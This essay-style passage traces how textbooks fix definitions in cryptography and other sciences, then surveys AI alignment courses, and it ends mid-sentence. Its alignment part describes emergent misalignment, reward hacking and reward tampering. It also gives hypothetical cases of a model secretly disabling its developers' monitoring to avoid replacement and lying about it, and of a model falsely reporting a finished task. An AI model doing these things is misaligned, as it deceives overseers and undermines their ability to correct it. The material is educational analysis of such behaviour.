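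Finding such an input is infeasible with 160-bit keys, but such inputs exist, and the definition takes them into account. When Koblitz and Menezes redid Bellare's calculation with this attack, the guarantee fell to at most $2^{c/4}/\sqrt{r}$ queries, which is $2^{30}$ for SHA-1. This doesn't give anyone a way to break HMAC with a billion queries, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a break.

Bellare replied by email that concrete security is inherently non-uniform, and that he had no idea anyone unfamiliar with this would read his paper. Sandro Coretti and colleagues report that theorists generally consider non-uniform attackers the right model, even though it is "overly conservative". These are reasonable defenses of the definition, but they don't justify the figure of $2^{60}$, which came from comparing a non-uniform theorem with a uniform attack. If Bellare could make that mistake, students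 who have only read that the non-uniform result is better could easily make it too.

Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange raised a broader problem in a 2013 paper, *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete*. They argued that there must be programs that break standard ciphers, including AES with 128-bit keys, in far fewer than $2^{128}$ steps. Finding those programs would take more computation than an ordinary attack, so users are in no danger. But the usual definition of $2^{128}$ security requires that no such program exist, so the ciphers do not meet it. Bernstein and Lange also examined several ways to repair the definitions.

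Katz and Lindell avoid part of this difficulty by defining the adversary as an ordinary efficient algorithm. A student who moves from their book to Goldreich's will find similar-looking theorems that need a stronger assumption.

### Rogaway on taste

Phillip Rogaway, who developed the concrete style with Bellare, supports provable security but denies that the subject had to turn out as it did. Rogaway (2009) told the Eurocrypt conference that the community's work reflected the "sensibilities and assumptions within our disciplinary culture". A later version of the talk, *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016), contrasts this with Goldreich's view that cryptography is simply part of science. Rogaway suggests that physicists on another planet would probably arrive at something like quarks, but he sees no such necessity in cryptography.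 Koblitz and Menezes similarly remark that extraterrestrials would know about circles but wouldn't be using AES.

His evidence comes mostly from his own career. As a student at MIT in the 1980s, he learned that theory didn't deal with practical ciphers such as DES. When he moved to IBM, people asked him about Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT. He had never heard of it, and no MIT cryptographer had worked on it. He and Bellare wrote definitions for authentication and key exchange, but the idea took years to catch on because theorists found the problem uninteresting and practitioners had little interest in definitions and proofs.

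Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway next turned to CBC-MAC, a standard method of authenticating messages with a block cipher. At first they thought a proof was impossible because asymptotic definitions don't apply to DES, but then they realized they could state CBC-MAC's security concretely instead. With Joe Kilian, they proved that an attacker who sees $q$ messages of $m$ blocks can forge with probability at most about $2m^2q^2/2^n$ plus the insecurity of the cipher, where $n$ is the block length. For AES and a billion messages of one kilobyte, $q$ is about $2^{30}$, $m$ is $2^6$ and the extra risk is $2^{-55}$.

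Goldwasser and Micali defined secure public-key encryption in the early 1980s. By Rogaway's count, fifteen years passed before he, Bellare and two colleagues adapted the definition to shared keys. No mathematical obstacle had prevented this earlier, and Rogaway attributes the delay mainly to lack of interest.

Even that definition assumed, without its authors noticing, that encryption must be random and should protect only secrecy. Rogaway quotes Fleck on this: "What does not fit into the system remains unseen." Programmers often failed to supply good random numbers, and they expected encryption to detect tampering too. Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and others therefore worked out a different definition, in which encryption uses no randomness. The user supplies a value that must never repeat under the same key, such as a counter, and the receiver rejects altered ciphertexts. TLS 1.3 permits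 only this kind of encryption.

Rogaway now calls the belief that secure encryption must be random "pure construction", which goes a little too far. An encryption algorithm that receives only a key and a message does need randomness to hide repeated messages, and Katz and Lindell's proof of this is still correct. Rogaway and his colleagues changed what the algorithm receives, so the theorem no longer applied. His stories are good evidence that taste and habit decided which questions cryptographers asked and how long they took to ask them, but much weaker evidence that taste decided the answers.

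## Whether the textbooks came before or after agreement

For public-key encryption, textbooks came long after agreement on the definition, as Kuhn would expect. Goldwasser and Micali defined secure encryption in 1982, Goldreich posted his fragments in 1995 and published his first volume in 2001, and Katz and Lindell's introduction came out in 2007. Bellare and Rogaway were probably teaching the chosen-plaintext definition for shared keys, which they had helped to write, about as soon as they published it. That definition, which Katz and Lindell teach early in their book, dates from 1997, and 1997 is also the first year in the copyright line of Bellare and Rogaway's notes.

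### Leaving the foundations to a book

Kuhn thought that researchers in a mature field stop explaining their basic concepts and leave that job to textbooks. Some of the evidence fits this view. Hundreds of authors have cited Lindell's tutorial on simulation, many of them presumably to avoid explaining the technique themselves. Cryptographers still state the definitions they use in their papers, usually in a section called "Preliminaries", but they rarely defend them, whereas Goldwasser and Micali had to argue at length that the older standard was inadequate.

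The timing fits less well with the claim that textbooks brought about agreement. Researchers had stopped questioning the general theorem on secure computation long before Goldreich wrote out its proof for a textbook. Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz were still sorting out the wordings of chosen-ciphertext security two years after Katz and Lindell's book. Counting the pages that papers from different decades spend on definitions would test the claim properly, but nobody appears to have done so.

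The view of textbooks as a means of passing on what others have found is older than Kuhn. García-Belmar, Bertomeu-Sánchez and Bensaude-Vincent (2005), in *The Power of Didactic Writings*, trace it to the philosopher Auguste Comte in the early nineteenth century. They studied about 500 chemistry textbooks published in France between 1789 and 1860, and they doubt that creating knowledge and teaching it were ever as separate as Comte and Kuhn supposed.

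Owen Hannaway argued in 1975 that textbooks had made chemistry a science. In 1597 Andreas Libavius had to arrange a disordered collection of recipes into chapters, so he began with definitions and classified the recipes. Other chemists could then criticize his classification and try to improve it, which gave them a subject for research. Goldreich's second volume had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because the gaps readers found in its constructions gave researchers new questions.

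### Learning from solved problems

Kuhn claimed that students learn what a term means more from problems than from its definition. This seems to fit cryptography surprisingly well, even though cryptographers print their definitions in full. For years, they worked with several wordings of chosen-ciphertext security before anyone showed that these were not all equivalent. We would expect this if they had learned the idea from standard schemes and attacks, because the wordings agree on all of those.

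Bellare's mistake about HMAC is another example. When he derived a number from his theorem, he seems to have given more weight to key guessing, the first attack every student learns, than to the wording of his definition.

But Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz also needed the explicit definitions. The contrived scheme that met some wordings but not others resembled no solved problem, so they could judge it only by checking it against each definition. Kuhn's account leaves little room for this use of definitions.

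Textbooks also teach students how strict to be. *A Research on Kuhn's Theory of Science Textbooks* (Wang, 2020) describes a 1961 paper in which Kuhn argued that physics textbooks print tables of measured values beside calculated ones to show students how close an agreement physicists regard as reasonable. The tables don't test the theory, because students already accept it on the authority of the author and the profession. In cryptography, students learn from the word "negligible" how much chance of success an adversary may have, and no theorem could prove that polynomials were the right place to draw the line. Students who learned from Bellare and Rogaway's notes, which express that chance as a number, acquired a different sense of what is good enough.

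### A revolution that textbook authors advertise

Comte thought that teachers could not present an advanced science in the order of its discovery, since nobody lives long enough to retrace all the steps. They needed what he called the dogmatic order, a logical reconstruction of current knowledge. Cryptography textbooks follow this order, which is why secure encryption comes late in Goldreich's course and the Goldwasser–Micali scheme comes late in Katz and Lindell's book.

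*"Textbook Science" before and after Structure* describes a drawback of this kind of teaching. A purely logical presentation hides the historical accidents that can decide which theory is chosen when the rules don't settle it. Rogaway's stories about which problems his colleagues found interesting describe such accidents, and he told them in a lecture and an essay, not in his course notes.

Kuhn also expected new textbooks to conceal the revolution that had made them necessary. He was wrong about cryptography, since Goldreich, like Katz and Lindell, announces the transformation in his preface. If anything, all three exaggerate the break, because Shannon had defined secrecy exactly in 1949 and Rabin had published a reduction in 1979, before Goldwasser and Micali combined these two main ideas.

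Textbooks that play down a revolution can be accurate too. In *Textbooks on the Map of Science Studies*, Bensaude-Vincent discusses research on how Italian, Spanish and Portuguese textbooks treated Lavoisier's new chemistry, which historians long regarded as a model revolution. Many European chemists described it as a partial change, and she says most recent scholarship agrees with them.

Kuhn's broader point that textbook authors shape history to suit their purposes still holds. Chemistry teachers in his day no longer had to argue against alchemy. Katz and Lindell, however, had a reason to stress how much cryptography had changed. Koblitz and Menezes were attacking the new approach at the time, and many programmers had learned the subject from Schneier.

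Kuhn thought textbooks need rewriting when a science changes its language, problems or standards. The historian Adam Shapiro, whose criticism Wang summarizes, replies that a change in a textbook's purpose can be reason enough. He thinks Kuhn overlooked this because Kuhn wrote just after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, when American science teaching had the unusual aim of producing young scientists. Shapiro had school textbooks in mind, but his point applies to cryptography. Katz and Lindell revised their book in 2014, and Rosulek rewrote his draft, to serve practitioners and undergraduates better, although the standard of proof had not changed.

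### How narrow the training was

Philosophers have argued about Kuhn's view of scientific training since the 1960s. Karl Popper thought Kuhn's normal scientist was a victim of indoctrination who had learned a technique "without asking for the reason why". In *Normal Science*, Schindler replies that *Structure* never calls normal research dogmatic or uncritical, and that the passages people cite to show otherwise are about educating students. Researchers have good reason to keep a paradigm that has solved many problems when no better one is available.

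In cryptography, it helps to consider students and researchers separately, because experts were responsible for the best-known failures. Lindell published his proof about Bluetooth two years after co-writing his textbook with Katz, and Krawczyk's model of TLS came out before both that book and Goldreich's second volume. Rogaway's memories of MIT in the 1980s also suggest that cryptographers were narrow before the textbooks existed, and that the books at most passed that narrowness on.

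Graduate students of cryptography depended less on textbooks than the science students Kuhn described. Some courses assigned original papers, and some students wrote the lecture notes from which later students learned. Comte and Kuhn both saw readers as recipients of a finished subject, and García-Belmar and colleagues complain that neither considered how readers might change the subject's contents.

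Cryptography students also learned several ways to state the same idea. *Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on Kuhn, argues that a modern science can work with several paradigms at once, and that physics teachers already present more than one to a surprising extent. The three formats for chosen-plaintext security are equivalent, so they hardly count as different paradigms. Asymptotic and concrete security differ more. Goldwasser and Bellare taught both in a single week, and nothing suggests that this kept their students from doing normal science, so Kuhn underestimated how much variety a field can teach.

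### Whether the books recorded agreement or produced it

If a textbook only records an agreement, researchers should already be using its version before it comes out. Terminology provides a rough check. In 2001, people at MIT were using at least three names for essentially one kind of security. But Bellare, Anand Desai, David Pointcheval and Rogaway had already used the labels IND-CPA and IND-CCA, which researchers still use, in a 1998 paper on how the definitions are related. Katz and Lindell followed the research literature in their terminology.

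There is little sign that textbooks drive out the approaches they omit, as we would expect if they produced agreement. Katz and Lindell's textbook uses the asymptotic style, but Kakvi and Kiltz were still measuring the exact loss in a signature proof in 2018. People also still use the random-oracle model, although Goldreich would like to abolish it.

The clearest evidence that textbooks and courses had influence comes from details that began in them. Reyzin taught the form of semantic security that Goldreich had first written for a class, and Goldreich's enhanced trapdoor permutations became a standard assumption in later papers. These are small parts of the subject, though. Goldreich had also posted drafts and spoken to colleagues, so it is hard to know how much the printed book contributed.

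The best test would compare the first papers of people who had learned from different texts, to see whether Goldreich's readers state theorems asymptotically more often than readers of Bellare and Rogaway's notes, even when they work on the same problem. But many early readers were also the authors' students or colleagues, and would have picked up the style anyway. Kaiser's *Pedagogy and the Practice of Science* (2005) collected studies of how training affects the content of research. His *Drawing Theories Apart*, published the same year, traced how Feynman diagrams, a tool for calculations in particle physics, spread after 1948. Young physicists who had learned the diagrams in person carried them between departments before textbooks arrived, and each group adapted them to its own work.

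Someone repeating this for cryptography would look for people who had the book but never met its authors, such as students at most of the eighty or so institutions on Katz and Lindell's list. They would also have to find out which text each course actually used. García-Belmar and colleagues note that one can define a textbook by its purpose or by its use, and they chose purpose because it suited their questions. A study of influence would have to define textbooks by use. No such study of cryptography seems to exist.

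The reception of Kuhn's own book suggests where to look for the strongest effect. Matthews (2022), in *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, argues that science educators embraced *Structure* without appraising it. He objects especially to the claim that people working under competing paradigms cannot fully compare them. Kuhn later retreated from many of his more startling statements, but educators hardly noticed and kept building research programs on the original versions. Matthews is a severe critic, and other philosophers would dispute some of what he calls errors. Still, he describes readers who knew a subject through one famous book and had little contact with the specialists who were correcting it. In cryptography, the comparable readers would be engineers and people in neighboring fields, rather than doctoral students, who have a supervisor to consult.

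Cryptographers probably agreed on the core ideas (an explicit adversary, indistinguishability, and proof by reduction) before the textbooks were published, and the books recorded that agreement. On less central points, textbook authors chose, and occasionally invented, what later became standard. This judgment rests on scattered evidence, and a proper study could overturn it.

### Four other early textbooks

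In some fields the textbook came much earlier relative to the research, and the periodic table is the classic case. Dmitri Mendeleev began teaching general chemistry at St Petersburg in October 1867 and promised a publisher a two-volume textbook. According to Physics Today's *A look at the first published periodic table* (2019), which follows the historian Michael Gordin, the first volume covered only 8 of the 63 known elements. In January 1869 Mendeleev had one volume left for the other 55 and needed a way to treat them in groups. He arranged them by atomic weight and chemical behavior and had his first table within weeks.

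Mendeleev put question marks in his periodic table where an element seemed to be missing. At first he used them only to make the table work as a teaching tool, and he later came to see them as predictions. *The First Publication of Mendeleev’s Periodic System of Elements* (2020) uses archival material to show that he realized how important the table was while he was publishing it.

Writing a textbook could lead a chemist to the periodic system, but it took the discovery of new elements, not publication in a textbook, to establish Mendeleev's table. In Princeton University's *Science historian Gordin discusses Mendeleev’s periodic table, now turning 150 years old* (2019), Gordin says that five earlier tables had appeared, and that Mendeleev's lasted partly because other chemists found three elements he had predicted: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. He adds that Mendeleev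 also fought hard for sole credit and outlived his rivals. One rival, Lothar Meyer, had also published a table in a textbook, but Chemistry World's *Dmitri Mendeleev’s table was not the first* describes him as more concerned with organizing existing knowledge for teaching.

In the 1970s, Lynn Conway and Carver Mead were looking for simpler ways to design computer chips with very large numbers of transistors, known as very-large-scale integration (VLSI). Textbooks and courses normally appear only after industry has widely adopted a method, Conway writes in *The MPC Adventures* (1982), but in June 1977 she proposed writing the textbook first. She recalls in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (2012) that a comprehensive book with good examples "would appear to reflect years of mature practice". She listed Mead as first author, although she was the principal one, because he was a well-connected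 professor and few people had heard of her.

The book did contain something new that worked. Each chip factory had its own rules, often 40 pages long, for how wide and how far apart the wires must be. Conway replaced the lengths with multiples of one unit, $\lambda$, and the rules fitted on two pages. Wires on the metal layer had to be at least $3\lambda$ wide and those on two other layers at least $2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 2.5 microns, a metal wire must be at least 7.5 microns wide. When the factory can make finer features, the designer changes $\lambda$ and keeps the design.

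Conway and Mead tested the text on students while writing it. Classes at Caltech and Berkeley used the first three chapters in autumn 1977. A year later Conway taught from a nearly complete draft at MIT, with seven weeks of lectures followed by seven weeks of design projects. She had the students' chips manufactured and returned about six weeks after the course ended. Several worked, and she used the others to find mistakes and missing rules in the text. In autumn 1979, 124 designers at about a dozen universities submitted 82 projects. The book came out in 1980. By 1982 Hewlett-Packard was regularly using a video course based on it, according to VLSI Technology, Inc.'s *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1982).

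Most of this story comes from Conway, and one of the main instructors in the video course had been on her team. But the dates are clear enough to show that the textbook helped create an agreement among designers that did not exist when she started writing.

Differential privacy looks more like cryptography. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined what it means for a statistical analysis to protect the people in a database. The results should be almost equally likely with or without any one person's true record. In symbols, a randomized analysis $M$ satisfies the definition if for every two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible results,

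$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Dwork and Aaron Roth's 2014 monograph on differential privacy mainly recorded eight years of existing theorems, including the result that the values of $\varepsilon$ add up when several analyses use the same data. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Suppose people answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question truthfully half the time and otherwise answer at random. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability $\frac34$, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability $\frac14$. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The monograph could not settle which values of $\varepsilon$ are small enough, and people still disagree about that.

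Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* came out in 2000, six years after Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. This was early for a textbook of more than 600 pages, because existing machines had only a handful of quantum bits. But physicists had agreed on the mathematics of quantum mechanics since the 1930s, and Nielsen and Chuang could define their basic terms in it. The open questions were mostly about hardware and results nobody had proved yet, rather than definitions.

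Each of these authors had something solid to teach. Mendeleev had atomic weights that chemists had recently standardized and families of elements that everyone recognized. Conway had transistors and factories that already worked. Dwork and Roth had probability theory and cryptography's way of writing definitions. Goldreich had number theory, complexity theory and a definition that at least one scheme was known to meet, given a plausible assumption.

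The textbooks differed in how quickly their mistakes could be found. Conway learned within weeks of a course ending whether her rules produced working chips, and Mendeleev waited six years for the discovery of gallium to confirm his prediction. A definition of security or privacy has no test like that. Researchers can prove that it is consistent and that schemes meet it, but they may learn that it left something out only when an attack reveals the gap many years later.

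All four of these textbooks succeeded, which is why people still write about them. Authors who tried to settle a subject early and failed are much harder to find, so these four cases can't show how often such attempts succeed.

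## Alignment courses and textbooks, 2021-2026

Many newcomers to alignment have learned it from reading lists. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Small groups read a few papers and blog posts each week and discussed them with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of the program, has since run successors, and student groups have adapted the format. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), outlines an eight-week version. Participants meet weekly in small sections with a teaching assistant and have no work between meetings. They begin with machine learning and forecasts, and study "outer" and "inner" alignment in separate weeks.

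The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a program of several weeks in London for people who want to do alignment engineering. Its materials are free online. Participants fill in missing code for parts of language models and learning algorithms, and automatic tests check whether the code works.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024. The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced a free introductory course on Coursera in its newsletter issue *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

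University teachers seem to use these books as background. The page for Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course that several universities share in autumn 2026, lists Hendrycks's book as suggested reading. It also points students to another program's curriculum and to lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. Stanford (2024) built its introductory course mainly on research papers and advised students on how to read them.

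### Harvard's CS 2881R

Boaz Barak, who had taught cryptography at Harvard from his own notes, first taught CS 2881R, a graduate course on AI safety, in autumn 2025. While planning the course, he wrote in a post titled *Call for suggestions* that he hoped to draw on software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. He works part-time at OpenAI, and in the syllabus he warned students about this conflict of interest.

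Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025) required proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, along with Python and basic machine learning. A cryptography teacher might set the same prerequisites. However, Harvard's course evaluation (2025) asked students what background they had needed. One answered, "Anything?", adding that the course "doesn't use any real math". Others named programming and research experience, and hardly anyone mentioned proofs.

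Applicants to Barak's AI safety course had to complete "Homework Zero" by August 4, 2025. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) told them to replicate a version of a paper on emergent misalignment and offered up to $40 for computing costs. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported this effect in February, in language models they trained to write insecure code. The models then gave disturbing answers on unrelated subjects, for example that AI should enslave humans. Edward Turner and colleagues used data such as risky financial advice to reproduce the effect in much smaller models, which students could afford to use. As an entrance exercise, the finding was a candidate exemplar in Kuhn's sense, though nobody could yet know whether researchers would still care about it in ten years.

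In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in an interest form. About 65 took the course.

The class met once a week for two hours and 45 minutes. Before each meeting, students read papers and essays on a platform where they could comment on the text and reply to one another. Barak or a guest then lectured, and in most weeks a group of students presented a small experiment in about 15 minutes. Barak had given his cryptography students notes in which he had already chosen the definitions, whereas his alignment students started from other people's papers, each with its own terms.

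In the first lecture, Barak compared two kinds of definition of AGI. According to notes by three of his students, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, a definition based on capabilities might require AI that *can* do 90 percent of remote jobs at the level of a very good worker, while one based on impact might require that AI *has replaced* at least half of remote jobs. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, because companies take time to adopt new technology. Katz and Lindell teach this kind of comparison, in which students look for a case that satisfies one wording and fails another. Barak also presented three broad families of definitions of alignment.

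### The first student experiment

The student Valerio Pepe presented an experiment in the same class. He asked whether emergent misalignment also works in reverse, so that training a model to answer well in one area improves its answers in another:

1. He started with 50 questions about bioethics and generated 12 variations of each, then 10 variations of each of those, to get 6,000 questions.
2. He had a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, answer them with instructions to follow four standard principles of bioethics.
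3. He trained the same model on its answers, leaving out the instructions.
4. He tested it on questions about environmental policy, and another copy of the model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

The average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4, and coherence rose from 81.8 to 84.9. In a second experiment, Pepe trained the model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts unrelated to ethics. This time GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored the answers to a different set of questions. Alignment rose from 76.6 to 87.9, and coherence from 86.7 to 92.3. When he instead used answers written by other models and by people, alignment hardly changed and coherence fell to 75.4.

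In these experiments, "alignment" meant a score that one language model gave to another's answers by following written instructions. The definition is precise enough to produce numbers with confidence intervals, but the score may not measure actual alignment. Ordinary training raised it by 11 points and also improved coherence, so the increase may partly reflect better writing. Pepe had no independent standard of alignment to check the scores against. Cryptography students who test an attack don't have this problem, because the experiment in the definition determines whether the adversary has won.

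### Projects, grades and complaints

Barak's AI safety course had no weekly problem sets. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (September 2025), he explained that they were hard to design for such a course, and worried that students learned less when the lectures became too philosophical. He called the course a "tasting menu" because many of its topics deserved courses of their own. In the fourth week, the students wrote their own model specifications, which are documents setting out how an AI system should behave. He found the discussion so good that he thought it might influence future changes to OpenAI's specification.

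For the midterm project, students recreated one of five papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. They then wrote a research paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. One group's final project, listed in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden traits, such as a preference for owls, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

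Rinberg wanted assignments that were hard to do but easy to verify. He thought recreating a paper's main figure came close, and he added the twist so that students couldn't just run an AI coding assistant on the paper's original code. He also wrote that many papers on AI safety amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics could contribute by finding out when the thing stops working.

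Students rated the course 4.43 out of 5, against a departmental average of 3.99, but rated the feedback on their work 3.59. One group hadn't known how closely it needed to reproduce the published results and had to ask the staff near the deadline. Several students wanted more technical lectures or problem sets.

The sharpest critic in the evaluation wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of that work is speculative. This student wanted more time to question the guest speakers, many of whom worked at AI companies, and thought that posting recordings on YouTube discouraged controversy. Kuhn thought students accept a science on the authority of the teacher and the textbook. In this course, the authority apparently came from the speakers, and the field did not yet have a settled body of knowledge to teach. Other students, however, praised the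 course for presenting safety from many angles.

### The second year

Barak taught CS 2881R again in autumn 2026. The notes that Barak (2026) posted on his blog cover the first six lectures:

| Lecture | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Introduction |
| 2 | Training of language models | Cyber capabilities (Nicholas Carlini) |
| 3 | Jailbreaks and security (Carlini and Keri Warr) | Training and use of language models |
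| 4 | Model specifications | AI that improves itself (Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo) |
| 5 | Content policies (Ziad Reslan) | Economics (Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones) |
| 6 | AI that improves itself | Grading, reward hacking and alignment (John Schulman) |

For 2026, Barak moved economics from the ninth session to the fifth and replaced the speaker, OpenAI's chief economist, with two academics. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress that students had read and criticized the year before. Reward hacking shared a session with scheming and deception in late October 2025, and OpenAI co-founder Schulman discussed it together with grading on October 8, 2026. Model specifications and content policies do not appear in the first six session titles of 2026, though Barak may have covered them under other headings.

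As in 2025, students ran experiments, and groups of them wrote up the lectures. Cryptography students at MIT also wrote up their lectures in 2001, but the definitions they recorded were almost twenty years old. So much of the alignment program changes from year to year that a student's notes may go out of date before another class can use them.

### Four kinds of answer to what alignment means

The following comparison covers the textbooks and programs above, plus a convenience sample of university courses and student groups that posted outlines, slides or reading lists online between 2022 and 2026. The sample leans toward American universities. The wordings come mostly from introductory slides and course descriptions, so lecturers may have refined them in class.

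Wood-Thomas's Princeton lecture *AI Alignment and LLMs* (2022) takes its definition of the alignment problem from a paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues: how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026), from a course on AI safety, describes machine ethics and alignment together as aiming to make AI systems "moral and beneficial". *Week 2*, a set of notes by a student group at MIT, defines only outer alignment, as getting AI systems to optimize for what "we" care about instead of an imperfect stand-in. *Alignment* (2025), a set of slides for a course called Trustworthy AI, approaches the subject through model specifications and the training that makes a model follow them.

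If a user asks a chatbot for a cruel message to a colleague and it writes a good one, the chatbot is aligned under the Princeton definition, provided "a human" means the user, but not under the "moral and beneficial" standard. The MIT wording can't settle the case until someone says who "we" are, and under a specification the answer depends on what the company wrote. Barak acknowledged the disagreement in his introduction to CS 2881R, where he asked whether the goal was for AI to follow instructions, to have good values, or something else.

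These definitions of alignment differ on a request that a chatbot could receive any day, whereas the four wordings of chosen-ciphertext security described earlier differed only on contrived schemes that nobody would use.

Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the 2014 monograph on differential privacy, makes one source of the difficulty mathematical in his University of Pennsylvania course. Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, begins with the problem of combining the preferences of people who disagree. Companies often train chatbots by having people compare pairs of answers, then fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C as follows:

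- Ann: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cat: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that agreed with every majority would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. So "what people want" doesn't always determine a best answer, even if everyone's preferences are clear and perfectly measured.

### What counts as reward hacking

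In a well-known example of reward hacking from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Other failures look similar but have different causes. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end anyway. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal from it, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralization. A program could also get a high score by changing the file that stores its score, which is known as reward tampering.

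*Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025), from the same Trustworthy AI course, lists seven terms from papers published between 2016 and 2022 as "types of reward hacking", including specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization. The subject of the MIT outline is the gap between the intended goal and the one people wrote down, but the coin experiment had no such gap. An early draft of the AI Safety Atlas chapter on reward misspecification equates that term with outer alignment and gives reward hacking and reward tampering as separate examples.

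The three materials would sort the cases like this:

| Case | *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* | MIT | AI Safety Atlas draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles for points | reward hacking | reward hacking or specification gaming | reward hacking |
| The agent ignores the moved coin | reward hacking | outside outer alignment | outside reward misspecification |
| The program edits its own score | reward hacking | unclear | reward tampering |

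Hendrycks's textbook also includes the boat example, but names and classifies it differently from the MIT group. It calls such cases "proxy gaming" and discusses them under robustness, in a separate section from alignment.

All these materials agree about the boat, much as cryptographers agreed about standard attacks before anyone compared their definitions closely. Kuhn would have expected this. But students also need to know what to do about a failure. Correcting the reward might have stopped the boat from circling, but it would not have helped with the coin, where the reward was already right. Using one name for both cases makes this difference harder to see.

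### Scheming and deceptive alignment

Barak listed "scheming" and "reward hacking" among the notions the course might try to define precisely. His 2025 syllabus uses both terms in one session title but does not define them; the definitions came from the readings and guest speakers. The syllabus also proposes an experiment on how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead to "lying/scheming". The MIT outline is similarly brief and places deception in the week on inner alignment, which covers the goals a system acquires in training.

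Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in 2019 for a system that has acquired its own goal and behaves well in training so that its developers won't change that goal. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report, which is on the reading list for Barak's course, CS 2881R, reserves "scheming" for systems that do well in training in order to gain power later. Apollo Research, whose director Marius Hobbhahn spoke to the class, used a wider definition in 2024, under which a system schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share.

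Three invented cases show where they differ:

- A model behaves perfectly in training so that its developers will release it, and then starts taking control of their computers. All three definitions cover this case.
- A user tells a model to pursue a goal at any cost. The model finds out that its developers plan to replace it, secretly disables their monitoring software, and denies it. Apollo's definition covers this. The other two don't, because the model hasn't behaved well in training for the sake of a later goal.
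- A model gets an impossible programming task and falsely reports that it has finished. This is lying, and it would fit the experiment in Barak's syllabus, but it meets none of the three definitions unless the lie serves a hidden goal.

The second case matters because researchers can set it up in an afternoon and count how often models misbehave, while the first is much harder to observe. A student who reads that a model "schemed" in 20 percent of tests therefore needs to know which definition the testers used.

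All three definitions also refer to a system's goals or its reasons for acting, whereas security definitions in cryptography don't depend on why the adversary attacks. Two examiners with a transcript of the chosen-plaintext experiment would always agree on whether the adversary had won, but with a transcript of a false report, they could disagree about whether the model was scheming.

### Shared readings

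The reading lists overlap mainly on how companies train language models. Barak's 2025 syllabus and Roth's list share at least three papers. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) show how to learn a reward from people's comparisons, and Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) apply this method to a large language model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2023) remove the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Students in either course would therefore learn these techniques, even if the courses explained their purpose differently.

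Of the seven papers in the Trustworthy AI slides, only the one by Langosco and colleagues is on Barak's list. But the slides' seven terms appear to come from a 2024 blog post on reward hacking by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, which Barak also assigned. The post collected scattered terms in one place, as textbooks and lecture notes did for cryptography, and at least one lecturer seems to have adopted the whole list. This is codification on a small scale, though the post provides a list of related terms rather than one definition.

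### What teachers can mark

In many of these courses, students produce research, which a teacher can judge for care but cannot check against an answer key. The Fields Academy bases the grade on a final project. *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025), at the University of California, San Diego, combined student projects with hands-on homework. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, students write a proposal that states a hypothesis, describes their planned data and measurements, and reports any pilot work. They then give a presentation and submit a paper.

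Other exercises have right answers. ARENA's automatic tests can show that a student implemented a training algorithm correctly, but not that a model trained with it is aligned.

Roth's topics also suit problems with exact answers. One of them is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether an action would be worth $+10$ or $-8$ to its owner, and considers the two equally likely. If it acts, the average result is $+1$. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits for the owner, who knows the true value and allows the action only when it helps, the average is $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(0) = 5$, so waiting is best. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, the average becomes

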